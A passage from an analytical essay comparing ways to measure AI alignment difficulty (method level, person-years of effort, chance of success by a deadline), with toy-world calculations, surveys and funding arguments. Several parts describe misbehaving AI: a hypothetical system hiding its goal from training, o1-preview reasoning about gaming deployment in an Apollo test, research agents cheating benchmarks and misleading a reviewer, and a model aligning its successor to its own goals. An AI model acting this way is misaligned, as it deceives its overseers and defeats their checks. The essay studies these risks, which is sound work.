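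Shorter deadlines change the comparison more. If the deadline were certain to fall within 10 years, researchers in B and C would have no chance of meeting it, while those in World A would have a 10% chance despite the low uptake there.

Disagreements about uptake can also change the order. Someone as confident about easy worlds as Hubinger is in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* might put uptake in World A at 0.9. World A's chance of success would then be about 68%, the highest of the three, and ranking the worlds by success would give the same order as ranking them by method.

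An uptake of 0.9 in World C may be too high. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a hypothetical "AGI Corp" whose researchers spend years preventing deception in systems up to human level. They confidently apply the same methods to a more advanced system, but it has only found better ways to protect its hidden goal from training. In a world like this, developers may not look for a level-eight method because the one they have appears to work. If uptake in C were 0.5, its chance of success would be 10%, making C the hardest world by chance of success as well as by sufficient method.

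Carelessness may lower uptake in easy worlds, and false confidence may lower it in hard ones. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. If false confidence has the larger effect, uptake falls as the level rises, and the chance of success is more likely to agree with the technique threshold.

### P vs NP, Apollo and the steam engine

Olah's chart places P vs NP as harder than Apollo, but Apollo is harder when measured by labour. The 2026 estimate that compared alignment with steam engines and Apollo puts P vs NP at 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, close to its figure for steam-engine safety. Apollo took roughly 60 to 600 times as much labour as its figure for P vs NP.

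The figure for P vs NP is very rough. It starts from a language model's estimate that mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on the problem in the 55 years since Stephen Cook framed it. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from how much neighbouring research to include. The person who made the full estimate then guessed what fraction of the work needed to solve the problem had been done, and called the guess very arbitrary. The final range implies a fraction between a tenth and a half. By then, mathematicians had ruled out three approaches, and people working on two others were hopeful. Still, even if the upper figure were ten times too low, P vs NP would need less than a fifth of Apollo's labour.

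A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* noted that "alignment is as difficult as X" can mean that the two have similar safety issues or that they take the same total effort. For example, alignment could resemble P vs NP in needing a new way of thinking and still take far less effort than going to the Moon.

One of the two hopeful lines of attack succeeded in November 2026. It concerned the permanent of a matrix, a sum much like the better-known determinant but without the minus signs. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Researchers had considered proving this a warm-up for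 P vs NP since the late 1970s.

The next day OpenAI claimed another result, on how fast matrices can be multiplied, a problem Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than P vs NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he now felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". This is an expert's reaction within days of the results, and it gives no date for a proof. A day earlier he had said that nobody knew whether the proof would come tomorrow or in a year. P vs NP was still open in late November, according to the Polish news article *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* from RMF24.

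If Aaronson is right, P vs NP has become a poor label for a nearly hopeless problem. The mathematics hasn't changed since Olah drew the chart in 2023, but the chance of solving the problem within, say, five years has risen a great deal. Someone who chose "P vs NP" in 2023 to mean that alignment would probably come too late should check whether the label still means that in 2026.

The November proofs also make the labour estimate harder to interpret. A research programme called Geometric Complexity Theory had aimed directly at the question of the permanent and the determinant, but neither proof used it, so it is unclear how many of its person-years should count towards the solution. The AI systems' share of the work doesn't convert easily into person-years either.

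Another recent result gives some idea of the conversion. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported the company's claim that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours. If an agent also did as much in an hour as a mathematician, the total would equal 440 person-years, at 2,000 working hours a year. Nobody has shown that agents work at that rate, and the true figure could be far higher or lower.

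The 88 hours are more informative about serial time. People had worked on the problem for many years, and agents finished it in less than four days. But the 88 hours cover only the last part of that work. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer said everyone agreed that this would be the next of the great prize problems to fall, and other mathematicians were already closing in on a solution.

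AI could still shorten serial time in a world like C. If it cut the time needed for the eight discoveries from 16 years to four, C's chance of success would rise from 18% to 72%, making C the easiest world by chance of success as well as by effort. This assumes that the discoveries mainly require thinking. If each one requires people to train a new system and watch how it behaves for a year, faster thinking would save much less time.

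Fast research may also be harder to use. Mathematicians told NPR that they believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct, but that its 166 dense pages have taught them very little so far. A proof can be correct even if nobody understands it, and software can often check it. But a developer has to judge whether an alignment method's assumptions fit their system, which is difficult without understanding the method. If AI cut World C's serial time to four years but uptake fell to 0.2 because nobody understood the result, the chance of success would be 16%, slightly lower than before.

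### Problems that few people can work on

An exchange on an online forum gives another reason why labour and difficulty can diverge. One participant guessed that people need more ability to make progress on alignment than on AGI itself. Another agreed, but thought this was only weak evidence that alignment is harder for society. Newton, Maxwell and Shannon probably needed rarer ability than the people who helped invent decent steam engines or rockets. But steam engines and rockets were harder for society to invent, because they took more person-hours and probably more frustration and personal risk. All of these make a population less likely to solve a problem within a given number of years.

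This ability threshold resembles the technique threshold, but it measures how able the researchers must be rather than how sophisticated the method must be. A method may be simple to use and still require exceptional ability to discover. Yudkowsky's example of the function max(x, 0) shows that a better method can be simpler than the one it replaces. And many ordinary engineers may produce a sophisticated method by each improving a small part.

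A shortage of capable researchers affects the chance of success mainly by slowing the work. In the worlds above, all 2,000 researchers can contribute. If only 250 of them could work on World C's theory, its 4,000 person-years would take 16 years, even if none of the discoveries had to come in order. The chance of success would be the same as if the discoveries had to come one after another and took 16 years. The two cases would differ only if more people became able to help. Another 250 capable researchers would halve the wait if ability was the limit, but would make no difference if the discoveries had to come in order.

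Progress on P vs NP seems to be limited more by a shortage of capable people. Spread over 55 years, 3,000 to 6,000 person-years is only about 55 to 110 people working full time. According to the 2026 estimate, progress has been slow because the work is abstract and few people are qualified or motivated to do it, and scaling it up would probably be difficult without AI at least as capable as AGI. The November results suggest that AI systems can now add a lot of capacity.

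Person-years are also a less reliable unit when ability matters this much. Even a weak helper adds something when people are carrying water to a fire, but in theoretical physics a slower researcher may add almost nothing because others find the results first. A field could therefore double in size without doubling the useful work towards a solution.

In the same exchange, someone guessed that alignment is like both discovering Maxwell's equations and building rockets. If so, it needs a few rare insights followed by a great deal of engineering. The insights would determine the technique threshold and much of the serial time, while the engineering would make up most of the required effort. Progress on one part would then be weak evidence of progress on the other. A field could do 90% of the total labour and still be stuck for lack of an insight.

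### Do higher levels cost more?

How often required effort and the technique threshold agree depends on how the effort needed changes along Martin's scale. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* claims that it rises steeply, so the same progress takes much more effort at level seven than at level three. One reason is that more sophisticated techniques take more resources to develop. Another is that researchers cannot yet demonstrate the failures that occur at higher levels, so they must study toy models that may not resemble the real failures.

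According to the article, checking the result also takes more work at higher levels. At low levels, developers can rely on a model's scores for truthfulness and on how often it refuses dangerous requests. At high levels, even long, realistic simulations of how people would use the system, combined with probes of its internal workings, could give false reassurance. If the work does increase with level in this way, a world such as C, which is at level eight but needs less work than a level-two world, would be very unlikely.

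The claim is plausible, but the article offers no measurements to support it. It also describes the rise as exponential, which has no definite meaning on a scale that only ranks levels, because spacing the same ten levels differently could turn an exponential curve into a straight line. For the two measures to agree, required effort only has to rise at each step, whatever the shape of the curve.

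The point about toy models may weaken over time. The article describes a test in which Apollo Research told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a goal above all else. The model reasoned that it should choose the answer that would get it deployed, so that it could pursue its long-term goal later. The article treats this as roughly level-four behaviour, but notes that the testers set it up deliberately and left out many ordinary safeguards. Once researchers can produce a failure in a real model, they no longer have to study it only in toy models, so work on that level may take less effort.

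Martin writes in his 2023 article that progress gets harder further along the scale. But he also writes that interpretability might prove easier than scalable oversight, which shows that he didn't order the techniques by effort. The 2024 claim about effort is therefore a guess that doesn't follow from the ranking.

The remark about interpretability is weaker evidence that the measures disagree than it seems. Level six is oversight that uses interpretability, so developers need some form of both. If oversight takes 20,000 person-years and interpretability takes 5,000, level six takes 25,000, which is still more than level four. Level six could take less work than level four only if interpretability replaced much of the oversight work. For example, if interpretability let developers get by with crude oversight that takes 3,000 person-years, the total would be 8,000.

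Even that wouldn't make a level-six world easier than a level-four one. If the combination takes 8,000 person-years and works in both worlds, people in the level-four world can use it too, and both worlds need 8,000. For the order of the levels to reverse when measured by effort, the work required must differ between worlds, or the higher method must fail in the easier world. Both are possible. Wentworth thinks human feedback can make things worse than plain prompting, which would be a case of a higher method failing where a lower one works.

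In a comment on the 2024 article, McAleese objected that automation may keep a more complex method from being much harder for a company to use. Constitutional AI, for example, seems much more complex than RLHF, but AI does part of the work by supplying feedback. He suggested that in the worst case the effort of applying alignment methods rises exponentially with difficulty, and that automation might reduce this to a linear rise. In the best case, AI takes over all the extra work and the curve of human effort is flat. Martin replied that his curve assumed no AI help, which he accepted was unrealistic, and that even partial automation could change its shape significantly.

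McAleese's example concerns the cost of using a method, whereas much of Martin's argument concerns the work of inventing it. A method could be cheap for a company to run and still have taken decades to discover. A linear rise also keeps the levels in the same order, while a flat curve makes them tie. Automation reverses the order only if it helps much more at the higher levels. Suppose a level-four world needs 20,000 person-years of work and AI can do half of it, while a level-eight world needs 60,000 and AI can do 95%. People then have to do 10,000 person-years of work in the first world and 3,000 in the second.

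Recent progress in mathematics makes this less far-fetched than it would have been in 2023. The proofs about the permanent came with a version that can be checked by Lean, a program that verifies proofs. With Lean doing the checking, AI systems can try many approaches without a person judging each one. If level-eight theory consists largely of theorems, AI might do most of it, while scalable oversight still requires many hours of human judgement. But Lean can only confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. People would still have to find out whether a trained neural network satisfies those assumptions, and for a system too dangerous to experiment on, that could take the most work.

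## What should one believe about each measure, and on what evidence?

The worlds in the last set of examples had known figures for effort, level and uptake. Nobody knows those figures for the real world, so people can only hold credences about them. Different evidence should change a credence depending on which measure the credence is about.

A complete theory of how AI systems learn would settle the technique threshold, because whether each method on the list is enough depends only on the target and the system's architecture. The theory would largely settle required effort too, but effort also depends on who does the work. Exceptional researchers would need fewer person-years than ordinary ones, and good AI assistants would reduce the number further.

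Even with a fixed set of workers, the effort needed depends partly on luck. The same 2,000 researchers might try the right idea in their third year or their twelfth, depending on where they looked first. Required effort therefore means the average total, or the range of likely totals.

No theory of AI could settle the chance of success by the deadline, because that chance depends on choices people have not made yet. Someone could know exactly which method is enough and how much work it takes, and still be unsure whether companies will fund the work or governments will slow AI down. A forecast may also change the outcome. If a published estimate of 20% led governments to delay dangerous systems, the true chance might rise well above 20%. A forecast is clearer if it gives a separate figure for each scenario, such as 20% if nobody slows down and 45% if the leading countries agree on a long delay.

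### Effort, skill and unlikelihood

Philosophers disagree about what makes something difficult, and their main proposals roughly match the three measures. Gwen Bradford (2016), introducing her book *Achievement* in *Featured Philosop-her*, says that an activity is difficult because it requires intense effort. On her account, complexity makes something difficult only if it makes people try harder. Talking in one's native language, for example, is complex but easy.

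Bradford also holds that nothing is difficult in itself, only for some person or group. Climbing Everest is difficult for humans, but we can imagine aliens who would find it easy. This is a good reason to say whose labour an estimate of required effort refers to.

However, Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity, as von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*. Otherwise a gentle task that went on long enough would be more difficult than an exhausting hour. Her "effort" is therefore not the same as person-years. Thousands of person-years of routine boiler inspection add a lot to required effort, but might add nothing to difficulty in Bradford's sense.

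The philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein argues that effort explains only one kind of difficulty, and that the second kind is a low probability of success. *On Being Difficult* (von Kriegstein, 2019) describes a dying boy who asks his father to turn a tree into a bonfire and his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. The father's task takes more effort, but the mother is more likely to fail.

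Bradford would reply that winning the lottery is improbable, and that people who call it difficult are speaking loosely. Von Kriegstein answers that one could just as well say that carrying heavy shopping home merely takes effort, and that calling it difficult is the loose usage. The philosopher Dana Nelkin imagines a woman who needs great effort to refuse a drink but has a 99% chance of managing it. The example shows that an act can take great effort and still be very likely to succeed, as one would expect if there are two kinds of difficulty.

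A probability of success has to be defined for a particular kind of person, and von Kriegstein tentatively suggests an adult of average abilities who tries to do the task. The condition that they try matters for alignment because a developer who knows how to align a system but doesn't bother lowers the chance of success by the deadline without making alignment more difficult in von Kriegstein's sense.

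Von Kriegstein also treats outside resources differently from talent. Most people lack the money for an expensive car, but that doesn't make buying one difficult, so we should ask whether an average person with the money could do it. Time before the deadline seems more like money than talent. If researchers would probably fail in five years and succeed in fifty, we can say either that alignment is difficult or that they are short of time. His account therefore gives the chance that a serious attempt at alignment succeeds within a stated number of years. This chance doesn't reflect carelessness or uncertainty about the deadline.

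The proposal closest to the technique threshold comes from Alex Guerrero, who thinks some things are difficult because they require skill. Judges rank the difficulty of Olympic dives by the skill they require, and most spectators could not perform them however hard they tried. Von Kriegstein objects that skill and effort can often replace each other. His first-year students have to work hard to see whether a simple argument is valid, while he sees it at once, and it seems arbitrary to say whether the task is difficult for them because it requires skill or because it requires effort. Alignment methods may be similar. If very many careful human ratings could do the same job as a clever oversight method, the threshold would be at level two, but that low level would not reflect the labour involved.

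### From a belief about methods to a forecast

To get a forecast from a credence about the technique threshold, one also needs a chance of success for each level. In a hypothetical example, Priya and Lars both have a credence of 0.3 that a low-level method is enough, 0.5 that alignment takes a middle-level one, and 0.2 that it takes a high-level one. Priya expects a distant deadline and careful companies, while Lars expects neither, so their forecasts can differ.

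| | Low | Middle | High | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Chance of success, Priya | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Chance of success, Lars | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The overall forecast is the sum of each credence times the corresponding chance of success. For Priya this is (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.53. Her forecast is almost twice as high as Lars's, although they agree completely about methods. Experiments on alignment techniques would do little to resolve their disagreement, so they should discuss the deadline and how companies behave.

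Nobody can work backwards from the forecast either. Someone who shared Priya's chances of success but had credences of 0.1, 0.33 and 0.57 would also arrive at 28%. That person and Lars would give the same survey answer about the chance of success, for quite different reasons.

### Counting the deadline twice

Suppose Priya learns that the deadline is much closer than she thought, and lowers her chances of success to match Lars's. Her forecast falls from 53% to 28%. If she also decides that alignment "looks harder now" and changes her credences to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, her forecast falls again, to about 15%. Changing her credences is a mistake, because an earlier deadline doesn't change which methods work. She would have a reason to change them only if the news was also evidence about which methods work, for example if AI had sped up through a sudden jump in ability that defeated existing oversight.

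The same mistake can happen when people combine each other's estimates. A researcher says there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, meaning a 50% chance that people won't solve it and apply the solution in time. A forecaster thinks this is about the problem alone, so they multiply the remaining 50% by a 60% chance that the deadline is late enough and a 70% chance that developers use the solution, and get a 21% chance of success. But the researcher had already allowed for early deadlines and careless developers, so the forecaster should have left the estimate at 50%.

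One can check whether an estimate already includes a deadline by asking the researcher whether the estimate would change if the deadline moved by ten years.

### Two beliefs about effort that change places

A belief about required effort also needs converting, which takes more than a single best guess. Suppose one person thinks alignment will take between 5,000 and 500,000 person-years, and another thinks between 20,000 and 80,000. Both treat every factor of two within their range as equally likely, as in the log-uniform model. The first person's median is 50,000 and the second's is 40,000, so the first expects alignment to take more work.

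| Work done by the deadline | Chance of success, wide range | Chance of success, narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 person-years | 39% | 29% |
| 60,000 person-years | 54% | 79% |

If people do only 30,000 person-years of work, the person who expects alignment to take more work is the more hopeful of the two, because their wide range of estimates includes some very easy cases. Above about 36,000 person-years, the other person is more hopeful. Which of them thinks alignment is harder therefore depends on how much work people will do.

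A lack of success can support either the narrow range or the wide one, depending on how much work has been done. Suppose an observer starts with equal credence in each. If 20,000 person-years pass without a solution, the observer's credence in the narrow range should rise to 59%, because success by then was impossible under the narrow range but had a 30% chance under the wide one. If there is still no solution at 60,000, the observer should have 69% credence in the wide range, because most of the narrow range lies below that point.

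### What surveys have asked

Survey answers are hard to use as a source for these credences because the questions combine the measures in different ways. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Rob Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. The first question was about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. The second was about the chance of the same outcome because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

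Bensinger explained that respondents to the first question could imagine a world like ours, except that 10,000 top researchers spent the equivalent of 200 years on AI safety well before AGI, and then judge how likely our future was to be drastically worse than that world's. The question therefore measures the gap between the work alignment needs and the work people will do. Someone certain that alignment is trivial should give a very low answer, but so should someone certain that it is impossible, since even 200 years of research would not help. Their answers would differ only on the second question.

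The second question is closer to the chance of failure by the deadline, and it includes whether developers adopt a solution. One respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, gave three reasons for the gap. The developer might apply a solution badly or not at all, aligned systems might always be less capable and lose out to competitors, or alignment might be impossible. Another answered 20% and 90% because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

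Respondents read the first question in different ways. One person answered 68% and 63%, and counted failures to apply safety research under the first question. Another answered 15%, assuming that the 10,000 researchers would leave a blueprint that AGI's builders might ignore. If the researchers built the AGI themselves, this person's answer would rise to about 30%. Bensinger also warns that people's views may have affected whether they replied.

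In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Asked how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI, 36% chose "harder" and 21% "much harder". Most questions went to only some of the participants, so these percentages are not shares of all 2,778.

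"Harder" could refer to any of the three measures. The comparison between alignment and other problems also shifts over time. In the same survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. If OpenAI's claim about Navier–Stokes is right, AI took about three. Alignment could now seem harder relative to other problems only because those problems turned out to be easier than expected.

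The survey also found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. This is consistent with a majority calling alignment harder than other AI problems, because a harder problem can still have a good chance of being solved, and a good outcome might not require solving it.

Wording may greatly change such answers. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. They do not know what explains the gap. It is a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event, but the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. A gap of ten percentage points between two differently worded surveys about alignment is therefore weak evidence that the two groups disagree.

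Surveys also use different targets. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Such a system might still be unable to do many of the other jobs in AI Impacts' definition, so developers might have to align it much sooner.

### What one finding does to each measure

New evidence can have a large effect on one measure and almost none on another. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, is a good test case. In it, AI agents did alignment research on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

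For each of ten failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely. For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also improved the model on the hidden one.

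The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to work out a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is not quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the researchers received $150.

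The finding is a reason to lower estimates of the human effort required to fix failures that people can already measure. Suppose alignment still needs 90,000 person-years of work, a fifth of it is on such failures, and agents can take over 90% of that fifth. The human work then falls by 18%, to 73,800 person-years. If the share is only a twentieth, the human work falls by 4.5%. The study doesn't show which share is right, and people still have to choose or build the benchmarks.

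The finding should change beliefs about the technique threshold less. The agents mostly used familiar kinds of training. For power seeking, for example, 95% of their methods trained the model to prefer some answers over others. This shows that low-level methods can reduce these ten failures in present models, but that would probably be true even if the same methods would fail on a superintelligence. Suppose Priya thinks the result had a 90% chance if a low-level method is enough, 80% if alignment takes a middle-level one and 70% if it takes a high-level one. Her credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in these three cases should then become about 0.33, 0.49 and 0.17.

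Another part of the study is more relevant to level five, where AI systems help align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on a general capability index. Supervising a far more capable system could be much harder.

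Level five also requires trustworthy researchers. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their methods. None of these attempts became a reported result, which is reassuring about this set-up, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

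Research without benchmarks is harder to trust because it may contain the undetected errors that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns about. When a search finds no solution, people at least know that they have failed. Chen and colleagues chose tasks where benchmarks, rather than human judgement, show whether a method works. They accept that their results may not carry over to tasks without such benchmarks.

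It is unclear whether the study should raise or lower one's estimate of the chance of success by the deadline. Automated researchers would get more alignment work done in time, and cheap methods are easier to adopt. But similar agents can also work on making AI more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures will appear only when AI works on its own for days, so testing each fix for them will take far longer than 30 minutes.

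Priya's forecast could therefore rise or fall. Under her new credences, it rises from 53% to 59% if she thinks the agents raise the chance of success to 0.93 at the low levels and 0.55 at the middle ones, and make no difference at the high ones. It falls to 50% if she thinks they also bring the deadline closer, so that the chances become 0.85, 0.42 and 0.04. In the second case, the study has made her slightly more optimistic about methods but slightly less optimistic about the outcome.

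### Have researchers met the hard part yet?

Hubinger thinks current models are quite well aligned, but he expects alignment to become much harder once people can no longer directly check what models do. The methods that work now have not been tested under those conditions. He added in an online discussion that a misaligned model wouldn't need to be able to seize power itself. If developers used it to help design its successor, it could align the successor with its own goals and leave seizing power to later models.

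If he is right, good behaviour in present models is weak evidence about the technique threshold. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a hypothetical company, AGI Corp, whose methods worked for years on weaker systems before failing on a stronger one. So even if careful human feedback succeeds on a fairly weak system, level eight is still possible. Failures can be more informative. If careful human feedback failed on such a system, and better feedback could not fix the problem, that would be strong evidence against the lowest levels.

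Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, draws the opposite conclusion. According to Transformer, he thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each mistake, because progress has been extremely smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. He expects each aligned model to help align the next, slightly smarter one.

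Hubinger accepts that this is the main plan and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working. He worries that the gap between one model and the next will keep growing, since the length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially. Another participant objected that whether the gap is growing depends on the scale. The logarithm of task length has grown linearly, and so have scores on a broad index of benchmarks. Neither scale measures how well one model can supervise the next, which the plan depends on. It would be more useful to have a weaker model oversee a stronger one that makes mistakes on purpose, and test whether the weaker model catches fewer of them as both improve.

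Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful than Hubinger. Transformer quotes his argument that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. But he agrees that the evidence is limited, and said that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. The mathematical results of November 2026 make that less true in mathematics, but they are a weak test of oversight because software can check a proof even if no person can follow it.

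Leike also said that being solvable doesn't mean the problem has been solved, and that people have to keep working on it. His hope is mainly about the problem itself, so someone could share it and still give a low chance of success by the deadline if they expected companies to stop that work or run out of time.

A few researchers have changed their forecasts a lot. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. To justify a drop from 45% to 6.5%, new evidence would have to be about twelve times as likely in worlds where people survive as in worlds where they don't. If Hubinger is right that worlds where alignment is hard would look much the same at this stage as worlds where it is easy, the behaviour of current models cannot be evidence that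 strong.

Dalrymple's estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so it is nearly a claim about the technique threshold, namely that existing methods are probably enough to prevent extinction. The two claims differ because people might survive a failure of alignment, or contain a misaligned system without fixing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That could include disasters caused by people misusing aligned AI, so he and Dalrymple may disagree less about alignment than their figures suggest.

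## What should be done under each measure?

Estimates of difficulty matter mainly because they affect decisions. An estimate of required effort helps funders decide how much money and how many people alignment work needs. An estimate of which method would be sufficient helps researchers choose what to work on. The chance of success by the deadline can show whether slowing AI down or changing companies' conduct would do more good than extra research.

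### Three actions in three worlds

The invented Worlds A, B and C, which each measure ranked differently, also call for different actions. World A has low uptake, World B needs the most work, and World C needs 16 years of discoveries made in order. Suppose people could take one of these actions:

- Double the pace of work from 2,000 to 4,000 person-years a year.
- Delay the deadline by four years, while alignment research continues at its usual pace.
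- Raise uptake to 0.9, for example with a law that makes developers use a sufficient method once it exists.

| Chance of success | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Double the pace | 0.175 | 0.675 | 0.18 |
| Delay by four years | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Raise uptake to 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

In World A, doubling the pace raises the chance of finishing in time from 75% to 87.5%, but developers still apply the method only a fifth of the time. In World B, where developers already apply the method 90% of the time, doubling the pace lets researchers finish in year 5 instead of year 10. More labour changes nothing in World C, which already had enough. The delay helps World C because it moves the deadline from between years 0 and 20 to between years 4 and 24, which doubles the chance that the deadline falls after year 16.

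The best action is therefore to raise uptake in World A, do more work in World B and delay in World C. You can't tell this from any single difficulty score. Worlds A and C have nearly the same chance of success, but raising uptake does nothing in C, and delaying adds only four percentage points in A. World C also needs the least work, so someone who looked only at required effort might expect a few more staff to be enough. The technique threshold correctly identifies theory as the kind of work World C needs, but it doesn't show that hiring more theorists won't help.

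The table leaves out costs, which could change the choice. A four-year delay to AI across the world might cost far more than 2,000 extra researchers. The sizes of the actions are also arbitrary. In World B, a five-year delay would do exactly as much good as doubling the pace, and a longer one would do more. The effect of one action can also depend on another. Doubling the pace in World A adds 2.5 percentage points when uptake is 0.2, but about 11 when it is 0.9.

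### What extra funding buys

An estimate of required effort may affect the case for funding less than expected. In a later post in the same series as his threshold model, Cotton-Barratt compares spending an extra dollar on research now with keeping it for a year. The expected benefit of spending it now is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total spent so far, and k measures how tractable the problem is. The research is worth funding now if this benefit exceeds the interest the dollar would earn.

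Under the log-uniform model, k is p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. Suppose people have done 10,000 person-years of alignment work and are sure to succeed by 10 million. Then k is about 0.14. If they were sure to succeed by 100,000 instead, k would be about 0.43, so lowering the upper limit by a factor of a hundred only triples the value of an extra person-year. The amount of work already done matters more. If it were 1,000 person-years instead of 10,000, with the limit still at 10 million, an extra person-year would be worth about 7.5 times as much.

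A very hard problem can therefore still deserve more money. Cotton-Barratt applies a similar formula to nuclear fusion, using the field's yearly spending in place of the total so far. His illustrative figures are $5 billion a year in spending, $1 trillion a year in benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's level. With these figures, each extra dollar brings about $22 in expected benefits. He makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and for those that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

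Another exception is that an alignment solution that comes after the deadline may be worth nothing, whereas in the formula a solution that comes a year late loses only a year of benefits. In World C, an extra person-year has no value, however neglected the field is, because it cannot make the solution arrive sooner.

Under the required-effort measure, the field should grow by 50% a year, according to the 2026 estimate that compared alignment with steam engines and Apollo. To achieve this, funders would spend more on training, mentoring and grants for people changing careers. Companies and universities could also move experienced staff into safety work.

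Interest seems high enough, since applications to MARS, a training programme, rose from 319 for January 2025 to 658 for December. The plan is good for World B, but in World A it would mostly produce methods that developers don't use. The author also wants people to gain more time if they can, so the proposal doesn't depend on required effort alone.

### Which methods should researchers work on?

The technique threshold is the most relevant measure for choosing research, and Olah gave advice on that choice when he posted his chart. According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, he recommended any method beyond the "present margin of safety research", as long as it would reduce the risk in some scenarios and nobody else would work on it. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes the advice more narrowly, saying that he recommended starting with techniques slightly ahead of current practice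 and then moving up. Level-eight theory would qualify under the first description but would have to wait under the second.

Martin replied in the 2024 article that this may not always be the best strategy, because an insufficient method may do harm. Suppose alignment requires a level-six method, and a company perfects its use of human feedback. The model becomes more useful, sells better and passes more tests, but still has a hidden goal. The company now has more money for the next model and less reason to look for hidden goals.

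Whether the work is worthwhile then depends on one's credences. Suppose better human feedback adds five percentage points to the chance of success if a low-level method is enough, and subtracts eight if it isn't. The work does more good than harm only if one's credence that a low-level method is enough is above 8/13, or about 62%.

Martin draws four example curves of belief about which level is enough, and gives advice for each:

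| Belief | Who tends to hold it | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Probably easy, with some chance of being extremely hard | Many AI companies | Deal with the likeliest problems first, then move up |
| Spread widely across the levels | Some AI companies, and many evaluation and safety organisations | Keep moving up, but focus more on the middle levels and less on RLHF |
| Probably extremely hard or impossible | Many people who want a pause | Avoid middle-level methods unless they prepare for higher ones; improving RLHF may do harm |
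| Two separate peaks | Some alignment researchers | Improving RLHF is arguably harmless or useful, but theory for very hard cases also deserves resources |

The argument about hidden failures is weakest for methods that companies will perfect anyway. If a company will improve RLHF regardless, adding one more safety researcher hides few extra failures, and the main loss is the researcher's time. If nobody else would develop the method, the researcher makes more difference, but Martin accepts that this is a reason to work on the method even if it won't be enough. Olah's question of whether anyone else would do the work is therefore still worth asking.

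Working through the levels in order is a reasonable plan if the higher methods are quick to develop, but a bad one if they have long serial times. People aiming for level six can't skip scalable oversight, since level six builds on it. Level-eight theory may not need it, and could take many years of serial work. If people in World C spent five years on easier methods before starting on theory, they would finish in year 21, after the latest possible deadline, and their chance of success would fall from 18% to zero.

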